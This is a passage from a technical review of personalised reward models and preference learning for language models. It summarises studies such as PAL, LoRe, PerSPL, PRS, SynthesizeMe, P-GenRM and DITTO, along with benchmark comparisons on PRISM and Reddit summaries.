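Chen and colleagues prove that for a new user with m comparisons and K prototypes, the error from fitting the weights shrinks like √(K/m). The number of comparisons a person must supply therefore depends on K and not on D, the length of the list of numbers that represents a response. Errors in the shared parts add another term to the bound, about √((D² + DK²)/N), where N is the number of training users. This term is small only if N is much larger than D², which is a million when D is 1,000, so the theorem is of little use for estimating how many training users a real system needs.

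In practice, PAL did well with far fewer comparisons. On a version of the Reddit TL;DR dataset, in which people compare summaries of posts, it correctly predicted 91.6% of new users' choices after 10 comparisons from each user, while a method without personalisation predicted 55.4%. The task was easy to personalise, though, because the labels depended on summary length. Most users preferred long summaries and a minority preferred short ones.

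Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL can't fit users whose tastes lie outside the range of its prototypes. Non-negative weights impose a similar limit on LoRe and on Zollo and colleagues' simulated users.

### Which tastes can the data reveal?

The components can separate two qualities only if the training users weigh them differently. If every training user gave brevity and depth equal weight, their choices would depend only on the sum of the two scores, and we couldn't tell from the data how much each quality contributed. A system trained on these users couldn't represent Mara's preferences. Two training users with brevity weights of 0.9 and 0.4 would be enough in principle to separate the qualities, because their rewards for a response give two equations in two unknowns.

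Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, formalises this idea as a condition that the users' weights must together cover every direction in which a change to the components could alter somebody's best response. If they do, a simple learner that repeatedly refits its model and favours the highest-scoring responses has a bounded total loss of utility, however long it runs. With logged data, the number of comparisons needed for an expected loss of at most ε grows only like log(1/ε). If the condition fails, Kang proves that the total loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. In a simulation with ten users and ten components, the total loss levelled off well before the end of 400,000 rounds.

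Kang calls the diversity condition both necessary and sufficient, but the necessity claim may add nothing. The theorems assume a fixed list of users, a closed and bounded set of possible models, and a best response for each user that beats the runner-up by a minimum margin. These assumptions appear to guarantee the condition already, because two models that give every listed user the same rewards also choose the same responses for them. The theorem on logged data doesn't include diversity among its assumptions. Diversity matters more for people who join later, whose weights may depend on a distinction that the original users never revealed.

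Even a diverse population doesn't determine the components uniquely. Multiplying the component scores by any invertible matrix, and the weights by its inverse, leaves every reward unchanged. Learned components may therefore be mixtures with no simple name, which can make them harder to recombine for a new user.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, tested this with a reward model that combines several components using weights that depend on the prompt. Ordinary training produced components that behaved almost identically, so the researchers added penalties that pushed the components apart and concentrated the weight on a few of them. Adjusting the weights with 50 examples of a new preference then raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for the model trained without the penalties. The penalties also lowered general accuracy from 72.9%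 to 70.2% in a separate test.

### Using responses that nobody has labelled

Labelled comparisons are scarce, but a generator can write as many responses as a developer wants. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns a shared pool of unlabelled responses into extra training data for each user. It first trains a personal reward model on the labelled comparisons. For each user, it then fits a rising curve that converts the model's score for a response into the probability that the user would choose it. Responses with a confident prediction become "liked" or "disliked" examples for that user, and the rest go unused. The method then retrains the model on the comparisons and the new examples, and repeats the process.

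This runs into the shift problem, because the labels compare responses only within a prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. Both pairs are in the right order, but no single threshold can separate the liked responses from the disliked ones. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty, the square of the pair's average score, which pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. Adding unlabelled responses raised accuracy for the training users by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty, but lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points without it.

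PerSPL had the highest average accuracy on all four benchmarks in the paper. One benchmark used real votes from 38 active users of Chatbot Arena. With 12 comparisons per new user, PerSPL predicted 81.0% of their remaining choices, compared with 78.4% for LoRe and 78.1% for a shared model.

The unlabelled responses explain only part of PerSPL's lead. On Reddit summaries, PerSPL reached 70.7% for training users, against 65.3% for LoRe, which has the same kind of scoring layer. But PerSPL still reached 69.5% without the unlabelled responses or the penalty, so most of the difference came from other details of training. The benefit of unlabelled responses also depends on their source. In a test with deliberately noisy labels, they added 3.2 points when they came from the same generators as the labelled responses, and 0.7 points when they all came from other generators.

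### Published comparisons disagree

Research groups have reported different results on whether personal rewards beat a shared one, even on the same benchmark. PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues' benchmark of simulated users, has a setting in which users' tastes are fairly similar. For new users in that setting, Bose and colleagues report 96.1% accuracy for the personalized method LoRe and 93.1% for a shared model, and Xu and colleagues report 94.0% and 89.0%. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports the opposite order, with 92.5% for LoRe and 94.6% for the shared model, which also beat VPL, PAL and PReF. In each of the three papers, the method it introduces scores highest.

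PersonalLLM also suits LoRe unusually well, because its simulated users follow LoRe's formula. Bose and colleagues paired each user's favourite of eight responses with the least favourite, so general quality was enough to decide many comparisons. This pairing helps explain why the shared model was right 86% of the time even for the most diverse users.

### The shared model wins on PRISM

Rezk, Pan and colleagues broadly retested these methods in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, published in December 2025. On PRISM, they trained every reward model from the same 0.5-billion-parameter language model, using about 22 comparisons from each of 1,232 people, and tested the models on 139 new people. The main results use only one test comparison per new person because another part of the study required a lot of computation. An appendix gives the accuracy on all the test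 comparisons.

| Reward model | One comparison per person | All test comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% |
| LoRe, alternating training | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| Separate network per user, better of two versions | 60.4% | 49.7% |

The shared model beat every personal one on both measures. Its lead was much narrower on the full split, which is more reliable because the smaller set of 139 comparisons has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. A shared model's advantage also depends on its design. A second shared model, which averaged its score over all the words in a response, reached only 62.1% and 59.2%, behind several of the personal models.

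These results matter for best-of-N because it ranks finished responses. If the test pairs resembled random candidates and people chose without error, the full-split accuracies would correspond to correlations with the user's utility of 0.44 for the shared model, 0.39 for PReF and 0.20 for LoRe. In the normal model, choosing from 16 candidates would then raise the user's utility on average by 0.78, 0.69 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

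The original papers reported much better results on PRISM. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% for LoRe on new users and 61.0% for a shared model, but according to Rezk and colleagues, the released code doesn't reproduce this because of a problem in preparing the dataset. PReF works best when many people judge the same pair of responses, and PRISM has almost no such overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore didn't train PReF on PRISM's real choices, but had a language model play the participants and supply 50 judgements for each pair. PReF may therefore work well on data that a developer collects for the purpose but poorly on ordinary conversations.

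### Good rankings, unchanged text

Rezk and colleagues also asked whether accurate reward models lead to better text. They used a form of reward-guided decoding that adds a multiple of the reward to the log-probability of each likely next word and picks the word with the highest total.

They first checked whether this combined score ranked the user's chosen response above the rejected one. A reward model's own accuracy poorly predicted the accuracy of the combined score. Across the Reddit and PRISM tests, the rankings of methods by these two accuracies had a Kendall's τ of 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

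To judge the generated text itself, the researchers built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of academic papers. In each comparison, the chosen title is the author's own, and the rejected one belongs to a paper with a similar abstract. The generator reads an abstract and writes a title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words that title shares with the real one. The test had 126 new users with about 49 comparisons each.

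The shared reward model ranked 85.0% of the title pairs correctly, and LoRe ranked 65.6% correctly. With the largest generator, titles produced with these two models scored 45.96 and 45.97 on ROUGE-1. The small difference suggests that neither reward affected the wording much. The best personal model was also within 0.03 points of the shared one at every generator size.

| Generator size (parameters) | No guidance | Shared reward | Best personal reward | Retrieved examples |
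|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

The last column shows a much simpler method, which uses no reward model. The system finds the user's most relevant past comparisons and puts them in the prompt as examples. The smallest generator did slightly worse with these examples than without any help, but the generators with 3 and 7 billion parameters did better with them than with any reward model, by almost 3 points at the larger size. Some of this gain may come from subject matter, since researchers reuse technical words from one title to the next.

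None of the usual measures of a reward model predicted ROUGE-1. Kendall's τ between ranking accuracy and ROUGE-1 was between −0.15 and −0.11. Earlier work had often used the same reward model to guide the text and to judge it, so Rezk and colleagues tried this too. The shared model scored its own guided titles above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, and a version of LoRe did so at least 96% of the time. With the 7-billion-parameter generator, however, guidance from the shared model raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.5 points, and guidance from that version of LoRe lowered it by 4.4. The other personal models scored their own guided titles higher less often, from about 48% of the time for VPL to 74% for standard LoRe.

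### How far the negative results reach

LoRe did succeed in one of the three tests, which used Reddit summaries and simple stylistic preferences. With 2,097 comparisons per training user and 100 per new user, it ranked 82.6% of pairs correctly, while the shared model ranked 73.7% correctly. During guided decoding, its combined score was right about 81% of the time with all three generators, compared with 62% to 65% for the generators alone. Low-rank rewards can evidently work when users differ in a simple way and supply plenty of data.

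Pref-LaMP is also a weak test of personal taste. A reward model can usually identify the right title by how well it fits the abstract, without any information about the author. This would explain why the shared model reached 85% and the personal ones added so little.

The reward models had at most 0.5 billion parameters and the largest generator had 7 billion, far fewer than current assistants have. Larger reward models might learn better components, but larger generators would probably also make better use of examples, as they did in this study.

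The results on generated text apply to guided decoding, in which a reward model scores unfinished sentences. Most of these reward models were trained on complete responses, so they may guide decoding badly but still choose well among finished responses. Rezk and colleagues left out best-of-N because they considered it too slow for personalised text, but a selector as fast as Ma and colleagues' ranker removes most of the scoring time. The PRISM rankings don't depend on guided decoding, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

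In-context examples have failed in other conditions. Dong and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model three of a user's past comparisons and asked it which of two new responses the user would prefer. Its accuracy was close to random guessing on all three datasets.

### Minority users and safety

How much a personal reward can add depends on how often people disagree and how consistent each person is. Dong and colleagues call the gap between a shared model's accuracy and a person's own consistency the room for personalisation. On the Reddit summaries, a majority vote of five annotators matched each annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time, so there was little room for personalisation, and most methods performed about equally well. When users strongly disagreed, the methods differed in accuracy by up to 36%.

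One of the simulated users in Dong and colleagues' study agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. The shared model failed to capture this user's preferences, while a fully separate model succeeded. A personal model trained jointly on everyone's data had the best average accuracy of any method but only partly captured this user's preferences. Sharing data across users makes personal rewards practical, but it can also pull an unusual user's reward towards the majority's. Mara faces less of this risk than the simulated user if many others share her taste for short answers.

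Training a reward model on one user's preferences can also damage abilities that everyone relies on. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' comparisons. They tested it on RewardBench, which measures whether a reward model prefers good responses to bad ones in several areas. Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% after training on the two synthetic datasets, where users disagreed a lot, but hardly changed after training on the Reddit summaries.

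The users in one of those synthetic datasets differed only in the expertise, level of detail and style they wanted, so the loss can occur even when no user prefers unsafe answers. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of comparisons can overwrite what the model had learned. Methods that freeze the components and fit only a few weights should be less prone to this, but a user's weights could still reduce the influence of whichever component penalises dangerous advice. A developer can guard against that by using a shared safety check to remove unsafe responses before ranking the rest with the personal reward.

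## What does a preference described in words add?

A personal reward model has to infer from Mara's choices that she prefers short answers, which she could say in one sentence. That sentence can go to the generator, the reward model or both. If Mara never writes it, a language model can try to write it from her past choices.

### Preference-guided sampling

Ye and Ng built an early method on this idea in 2024, which they called Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling (PRS). It takes a prompt x, a preference z in plain language and a budget of N responses, and runs as follows:

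1. Add z to the prompt and sample N₀ responses.
2. Score each one with R(x, z, y), where the reward model reads the preference as well as the prompt and the response.
3. Ask the generator for written feedback on the top-scoring response, explaining how to bring it closer to z.
4. Give the generator the prompt, the preference, that response and the feedback, and sample the remaining N − N₀ responses as refinements.
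5. Score the refinements and pick the highest-scoring response from all N.

Ye and Ng usually split the budget in half. In their example, a user asks which visual aid best shows a timeline and wants concise answers backed by sources. The first response lists types of chart without references, the feedback is to add them, and the refined response includes them.

PRS draws as many responses as best-of-N, but some of them start from a good draft. If PRS draws every response in the initial sampling, it becomes ordinary best-of-N with a preference in the prompt.

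### Steering the pool and steering the score

Adding a preference to the generator's prompt changes which responses are in the pool, while adding it to the reward model's input changes which one is selected. Suppose putting "I prefer short answers" in the prompt raises the chance of a concise response to the wine question from 50% to 95%. If the system draws a single response, Mara gets what she wants 95% of the time. If it draws 16 and the reward model's input doesn't include her preference, detailed responses still score higher, so she gets a concise one only when all 16 are concise. That happens 44% of the time, so best-of-16 serves her worse than a single draw from the same prompt.

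If the reward model does use the preference and ranks the concise response first, Mara gets it almost every time, even if the generator wasn't given her preference, because a pool of 16 nearly always contains a concise response. The generator needs the preference when the response she wants is rare. For example, it writes her favourite kind of answer, a single line, once in 50 tries, so only 28% of pools of 16 contain one. If asking for a single line raised the rate to one in five, 97% of pools would contain one.

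Some of Ye and Ng's experiments leave the preference out of the score. When they compared sampling methods, the preference z was a fixed request for detailed, in-depth responses. Their reward model, UltraRM-13B, already tended to give such responses higher scores, so they scored with R(x, y). Putting the request in the prompt raised the rewards substantially, and PRS raised them further. Describing a preference in words can evidently help a generator produce the kind of response that the reward model already scores highly.

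Other tests compared PRS with ordinary best-of-N on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, without retraining the generators. These tests left out the stated preference and the written feedback, so any gain came from refining a good draft. With 32 responses per prompt, PRS raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 32.9% to 36.7%.

### Training on stated preferences

Ye and Ng also used the selected responses to retrain a Llama 2 generator with 13 billion parameters, in three rounds of 10,000 prompts each. They then compared its answers with GPT-4's on 200 AlpacaEval prompts, using the same request for detail. A generator trained on ordinary best-of-16 won 23.4% of the time without the request and 30.8% with it. Training on responses sampled with the request raised this to 39.2%, and training on PRS responses raised it to 43.2%. Each figure has a sampling error of roughly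 3 points, so it is unclear how much refinement contributed. Ye and Ng also acknowledge that the benchmark tends to reward detail.

For some preferences, a sentence in the prompt is nearly enough by itself. On ToxiGen, a test of whether models produce toxic text about social groups, the generator trained without preferences gave toxic output 3.9% of the time. Adding a request for a safe response cut this to 0.3%, and training with preferences lowered it only slightly further, to 0.2%.

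The most relevant test for Mara covered five traits that a user might ask for. All the generators received the same request, such as "I prefer short and sweet responses," and GPT-4 judged which response fitted the request better. The table shows how often two generators trained with preferences beat the generator that had only the request in its prompt.

| Requested trait | Trained with PRS | Trained with preferences, no refinement |
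|---|---|---|
| Humorous tone | 64.7% | 51.5% |
| Professional tone | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| Clarity | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| Thoroughness | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Conciseness | 43.0% | 44.0% |

PRS won on four traits and lost on conciseness. With 100 prompts per trait, each figure has a sampling error of about 5 points, so the loss could be due to chance.

If the loss is real, the reward model's built-in bias toward detail may explain it. When the request was for short responses, the PRS generator averaged 199 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the generator with only the prompt averaged 176. When the request was for thorough ones, the averages were 508 and 379. The PRS generator therefore changed its length between the two requests at least as much as the other generator did, but it wrote more in both cases. A reward model with a bias toward detail would produce this pattern if a request for brevity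 only partly offset that bias. Ye and Ng didn't test how the request changed the reward model's ranking of short and long responses, so this explanation is an inference. Refinement can't be the only cause, since the generator trained without it also lost.

Written feedback raised the rewards for some generators but not for others. PRS beat the other sampling methods with or without it. For one of the three generators that the researchers examined more closely, the best refinement beat the best first attempt less than half the time.

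These tests involved no real users. GPT-3.5 wrote the training preferences, each for a prompt paired with one of 222 professions, and GPT-4 wrote 20 wordings of each test trait. Such preferences are clear and complete, so they are easier to follow than what people usually type, and many people don't describe their preferences at all.

### Inferring a description from past choices

A language model can serve as the scorer by reading a prompt and two responses and naming the better one, in which case researchers call it an LLM judge. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) personalises such a judge by turning a user's past choices into a persona, a short description of what that person seems to want.

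A choice doesn't come with a reason. Mara may have picked the concise wine response because it was short, or because it advised using cold water. SynthesizeMe therefore tests possible reasons against the user's past choices. The judge looks at a past pair, explains which response the user might prefer and why, and makes a prediction. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts choices it had held back. A language model writes the persona from those explanations. The method then searches for the past choices most useful as in-context examples alongside the persona.

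Ryan and colleagues tested this on 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 participants in PRISM. They kept only pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed, so a judge without information about the user should do little better than chance. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | not available | 53.9% |
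| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Example choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and example choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| None, but a shared reward model fine-tuned on similar data | 71.5% | 63.5% |

The judge's 95% confidence intervals are about ±4 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.2 on PRISM. The persona alone didn't help this judge, and adding it to the examples didn't improve on the examples alone. Smaller judges benefited more from personas. An 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7% to 59.2% with a persona, when it used persona-writing instructions that the researchers had developed with the 70-billion-parameter model. A large model may be able to draw its own conclusions from the examples, in which case a written summary only loses detail.

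The shared reward model did much better than any of the judges, even though the researchers had chosen pairs without an obvious winner. It had trained on thousands of comparisons from the same two platforms, including the test users' earlier choices. Adding personas to its training and input moved its accuracy up or down by about one point at most, so Ryan and colleagues recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for LLM judges. A developer with plenty of comparisons from the right population may gain more by fitting a shared model to them than by describing each user.

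#### How personal are the personas?

Ryan and colleagues compared the personas with the sentence or two that PRISM participants had written about what they wanted from a language model. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a persona from the largest model strongly matched its own user's statement 56% of the time and a randomly chosen user's statement 46% to 47% of the time.

The gap of about ten points shows that the personas contain some information about individuals, but most of the matches would have occurred by chance. Many people ask for accurate and clear answers, so a persona that mentions accuracy and clarity fits nearly half of them. Ma, Gao and colleagues found a similar overlap in their benchmark's rubrics. Even rubric points drawn from one person's stated needs often called for clear structure or practical advice, which a general reward model already favours.

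A persona still has an advantage over a list of fitted weights because Mara can read it. Hers might say that she enjoys analytical depth, as 93 of the Chatbot Arena personas did, and she could correct it if that were wrong. A persona can also be used with other models. Personas and examples that one model had selected usually helped other models, including larger ones.

### Judging from a writing sample

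A description can be based on a person's writing as well as their past choices. The reward model in *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reads a single text by the person and two candidate texts. It writes an analysis of how each candidate compares with the person's text in features such as tone and phrasing, then scores both candidates.

The researchers trained it on about 17,200 pairs from news articles, emails and essays by 63 authors. A larger model wrote the example analyses, and the researchers discarded those that favoured the wrong text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for scoring the right text higher, 0 for a wrong or tied ranking and −1 for a badly formatted answer.

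The 7-billion-parameter PersRM-R1 picked the right text 94% to 95% of the time for five new authors and 92% of the time in genres absent from its training. Three ordinary reward models of similar size scored between 63% and 69%. Training the model to imitate the example analyses produced just over half of the improvement on the new authors, and reinforcement learning produced the rest. After reinforcement learning, the model also began generating its own criteria. For an author whose essay on gender discrimination centered on his work as a male secretary, one criterion was whether an argument rested on a personal story.

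An ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model did equally well without this training, so the method mainly makes the skill available to a smaller model. The task is also narrower than predicting preferences. In the data, a "preferred" text is either another text by the same author or a copy of the sample with a few synonyms swapped in. The rejected text comes from a different author or a language model. A model can succeed by recognising authorship, but people don't necessarily want to read what they would write. Mara, for example, may write long emails but want a three-sentence answer about a stain.

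Writing samples can also supply criteria for judging responses. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) starts from a user's past texts and uses rubrics to score how well a new response fits that user.

### A new rubric for each question

A fixed persona works poorly for someone who wants a short answer while washing dishes and a long one about taxes. The reward model in *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) writes a new description for every question. It reads three of the user's past choices and any stated preferences, infers what the user probably wants in the current situation, and writes a rubric of weighted criteria. It then scores the candidates against that rubric.

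The paper prints two rubrics for the same PRISM participant, one for a request for music and one for a question about moral responsibility. The music rubric gives 10 points out of 100 to creativity and depth, while the moral one gives 15 to philosophical openness. But the top three criteria in both are helpfulness, factual accuracy and fluency, which together get 65 points in one and 75 in the other. Most of the score therefore depends on qualities nearly everyone wants.

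On the benchmark that Ryan and colleagues created, the 8-billion-parameter version was right 72.7% of the time for Chatbot Arena users and 65.3% for PRISM participants, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a shared reward model of the same size. The standard errors are about 2 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.6 on PRISM, so the advantage is real but modest, at least on PRISM.

#### What stated preferences contribute

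In a preliminary test on part of PRISM, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model different kinds of information about each user. Its accuracy was 62.4% without any, 64.2% with the user's own statement of how the assistant should respond, and 64.0% with a persona that o3 inferred. Combining the statement, the persona and the user's ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity gave 66.2%. What people write about themselves and what a model infers from their choices therefore seem partly complementary, though each adds only a percentage point or two.

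Stated preferences also helped during training. In reinforcement learning, P-GenRM receives a reward for predicting the user's choice and a smaller one when its analysis covers what the user had asked for. Without the smaller reward, accuracy fell by about one point on both datasets. With only the first training stage, in which P-GenRM imitated analyses written by o3, its accuracy on PRISM was 57.1%, well below the shared model's.

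P-GenRM also needs enough history. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. A new user with one or two recorded choices would do better with the shared model. The large jump at three is surprising because extra data usually brings steadily smaller gains, and the exact threshold may therefore not carry over to other systems.

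#### Repeated scoring and similar users

P-GenRM writes its analysis by sampling words, so its score can vary between runs, and averaging several scores reduces this noise. The best version combined 16 analyses of the user's own preferences with eight based on similar users, and it reached 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. With 32 analyses of the user's own preferences and none based on similar users, it reached 75.6% on Chatbot Arena, so most of the improvement there did not depend on other users.

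Other people's preferences were a poor substitute for the user's own. Scores based only on eight similar users were right 66.9% and 57.7% of the time, below the shared model on PRISM. Using 16 similar users instead of eight, with the same number of the user's own analyses, removed the gain from averaging, presumably because the extra users were less like the target user.

A selector that writes an analysis for every score is slower than one that only outputs a number, which matters when there are 64 candidates. The extra reasoning also doesn't always help much. In *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to write a critique before each score. On machine-written scenarios, the generator trained with this reward model followed users' preferences 84.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after plain fine-tuning.

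Zhang, Lin and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter generator with P-GenRM's judgements. Three language models used a five-point scale to rate how well its responses suited each user, and the average rose from 2.95 to 3.35. A 70-billion-parameter model without this training averaged 3.16. The experiment didn't include a generator trained with a reward shared by all users, so the gain may come partly from responses that are better in general.

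### Weighted written principles

Words can also define the components of a reward, which often have no simple meaning when a system learns them from comparisons. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, write the components down first. They used a language model to turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how its models should behave, into 329 criteria. An LLM judge scores a response on each criterion, and the reward is

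reward(x, y) = Σ β_k · s_k(x, y),

where s_k is the score on criterion k and β_k is its weight. The experiments used 89 of the criteria, because many of the others rarely applied. The researchers estimated the starting weights from rankings by the language models they were about to train, which had the constitution as a guide.

They then changed some of the weights, chose the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and fine-tuned three generators on those responses. Shifting weight from liberal to conservative argumentation made the generators' answers more conservative, even on political topics that the training had left out. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made answers more helpful but also more harmful. Changing one weight can therefore change several behaviours, because responses that do well on one criterion also differ in other ways.

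Named criteria also make mistakes visible. In the reward fitted for Google's Gemma model, the weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. The researchers could see this weight and reverse it, whereas an ordinary reward model would have hidden the preference among billions of parameters. They tested penalties on sycophancy by asking each generator to rate the same text after the user had said they liked it or disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings for all three generators.

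In another test, the researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Generators trained with ordinary reward models learned much of the bias, while those trained with the written criteria changed little. One criterion measures whether a response treats people differently by gender, but none records which gender benefits, so the reward could hardly learn the stereotype.

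The same limitation is a problem for personal taste, because a phrase that Mara dislikes would not affect the reward unless somebody wrote a criterion for it. But careful wording of the criteria can remove one weakness of weighted sums. Gaebler and colleagues score excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback as separate criteria. Similarly, a weighted sum with separate criteria for answers that are too short and too long could represent the preferences of someone who dislikes both one-word answers and essays.

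In these experiments, developers set the weights for everyone, so all users still share one reward. Adapting it to individuals would be a natural extension. Five comparisons from Mara couldn't determine 89 weights, but the statement "I prefer short answers" identifies which one to change, though not by how much. Nobody has shown that users would be happier with the result.

### What happens with real users' conversations

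Many methods that rely on inferred descriptions have been easier to test on synthetic users than on real ones, and success with synthetic users may not carry over. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied the whole process using real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A language model first listed each user's traits, then other models selected the traits relevant to a new prompt and wrote a personalised response. Three hired annotators checked every stage.

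#### Errors in the inferred traits

The annotators doubted or rejected traits inferred from real conversations more often than those inferred from synthetic ones, by 22 percentage points. Zhang, Liu and August had GPT-5.4 sort the 1,225 doubtful traits by cause. More than half were overgeneralisations, such as deciding that someone is learning French because they once asked for a translation. Another 16% came from mistaking details of a task for facts about the person, such as inferring "has five years of marketing experience" from a fictional cover letter. A system that saw only Mara's question from the sink might also overgeneralise, recording that she always wants short answers and keeping her tax answer to three sentences.

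Many of these errors can be fixed. The researchers trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgements to flag poorly supported traits, then had the language model revise them. In a trial with 250 traits, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%.

#### Using too many traits

Even an accurate trait can be irrelevant. Annotators thought that about 20% of the traits they saw should affect the response to a given prompt, while five language models selected 40% to 60%. By majority vote, the annotators had marked most of the models' selections irrelevant. For example, a small model selected "the user is a creative individual" as a trait that should change its explanation of the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

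Training on the annotators' judgements again helped, raising the share of correct selections by that small model from 27% to 61%, but the trained model missed about a third of the relevant traits.

#### Personalised responses against generic ones

For the final stage, the researchers removed the earlier sources of error by giving the models only traits that the annotators had marked as relevant. Five models each wrote a generic response and a personalised one, and the annotators compared them on a five-point scale. In 54.6% of the ratings, the personalised response was equal to or worse than the generic one. The average rating was 3.18, slightly above the neutral 3 in favour of personalisation, but for some models personalisation made the responses worse.

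When the same five models acted as judges, their average ratings ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. Some of the open models favoured responses that mentioned a trait outright, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning," while the annotators were indifferent to such mentions. This makes it harder to trust results where language models were the only judges, including Ye and Ng's trait tests and the ratings of P-GenRM's generator.

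The researchers also trained reward models to predict the annotators' ratings, but the rank correlation reached only about 0.3. The best LLM judge reached 0.38. The annotators agreed only weakly with each other, with a correlation of 0.325 between one person's ratings and another's. If the target was the average of all three annotators' ratings, a perfect predictor could still reach about 0.77 at that level of agreement. Noise in the ratings therefore explains some but not most of the shortfall.

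The annotators were judging on behalf of WildChat users they didn't know. They saw a trait and said which response they preferred in light of it, but the users never saw either response. A stranger can tell that a mention of machine learning is pointless in an answer about laundry, but will find it harder to judge whether Mara would have liked the shorter response. Zhang, Liu and August acknowledge that the user should ideally decide.

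## What do people's own texts, edits and replies add?

The annotators in Zhang, Liu and August's study had to guess what strangers would like. Mara gives better evidence of her preferences whenever she writes an email, corrects a draft or tells the assistant that its answer was too long. Developers can use this evidence to train the generator, to train a reward model or to write a better prompt.

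### How much can one answer reveal?

A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit of information, and a choice among N responses conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is 4 bits for a pool of 16 and 6 bits for a pool of 64. The useful amount is usually smaller because people choose inconsistently. Suppose a new user comes from the population in which 30% resemble Mara and 70% resemble Tomas. Learning for certain which one the user resembles takes 0.88 bits on average, and one choice between the concise and detailed wine responses provides about 0.37 bits.

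There is no fixed limit on how much information a user's own text can convey. If the generator would have written the same text with probability p, the text conveys log₂(1/p) bits to someone who knows the generator. For example, a text the generator would write about once in a million tries conveys about 20 bits. Most of those bits concern the subject rather than the user's taste, so the count overstates what a developer learns about the user.

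More importantly, the user isn't limited to what the generator sampled. Mara likes single-line answers best, but most pools of 16 don't contain one, so her choices within those pools can't show that she wants it.

An edit combines both kinds of evidence. Suppose a friend asks Mara how to save a shirt, and the assistant drafts a reply for her using the detailed, 300-word response. Mara cuts it to 17 words: "Blot it, soak it in cold water with a little detergent, then wash. Check before tumble drying." If she had compared the two original responses, the system would have recorded only that she chose the concise one, though neither was what she wanted. A developer can also see from the edit how short she wants the reply and that she wants the warning about tumble drying, which only the detailed response contained.

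In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that one edit provides three training signals. The edited text is an example to imitate. It is also the preferred text in a comparison with the draft. Finally, a developer can use the number of changes as a negative reward. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Mara's edit counts as at least 283 deletions, although she may have made it in a few seconds by selecting whole paragraphs.

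### Training on texts the user wrote

The best-known method for learning from a handful of personal texts is DITTO, which Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, built on the assumption that a user's own text is better than anything the generator writes for the same prompt. It runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune the generator briefly on the user's texts.
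2. Have the generator write several new responses to the same prompts.
3. Form comparisons in which the user's text beats every generated response, and add some in which a response from a later version of the generator beats one from an earlier version.
4. Train the generator on these comparisons with *Direct Preference Optimization*, then return to step 2.

In DITTO's first round, four of the user's texts and ten generated responses to each prompt yield 40 comparisons without further work from the user. DITTO replaces the reward model because it changes the generator directly instead of selecting from a pool of responses.

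Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, using seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the author. On average, DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with the other methods, about 12 percentage points more than fine-tuning alone.

Sixteen people then took part, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting language models. Each supplied four emails, either written from scratch or edited from a GPT-4 draft, and later compared outputs for new email tasks without knowing which method had produced them.

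| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
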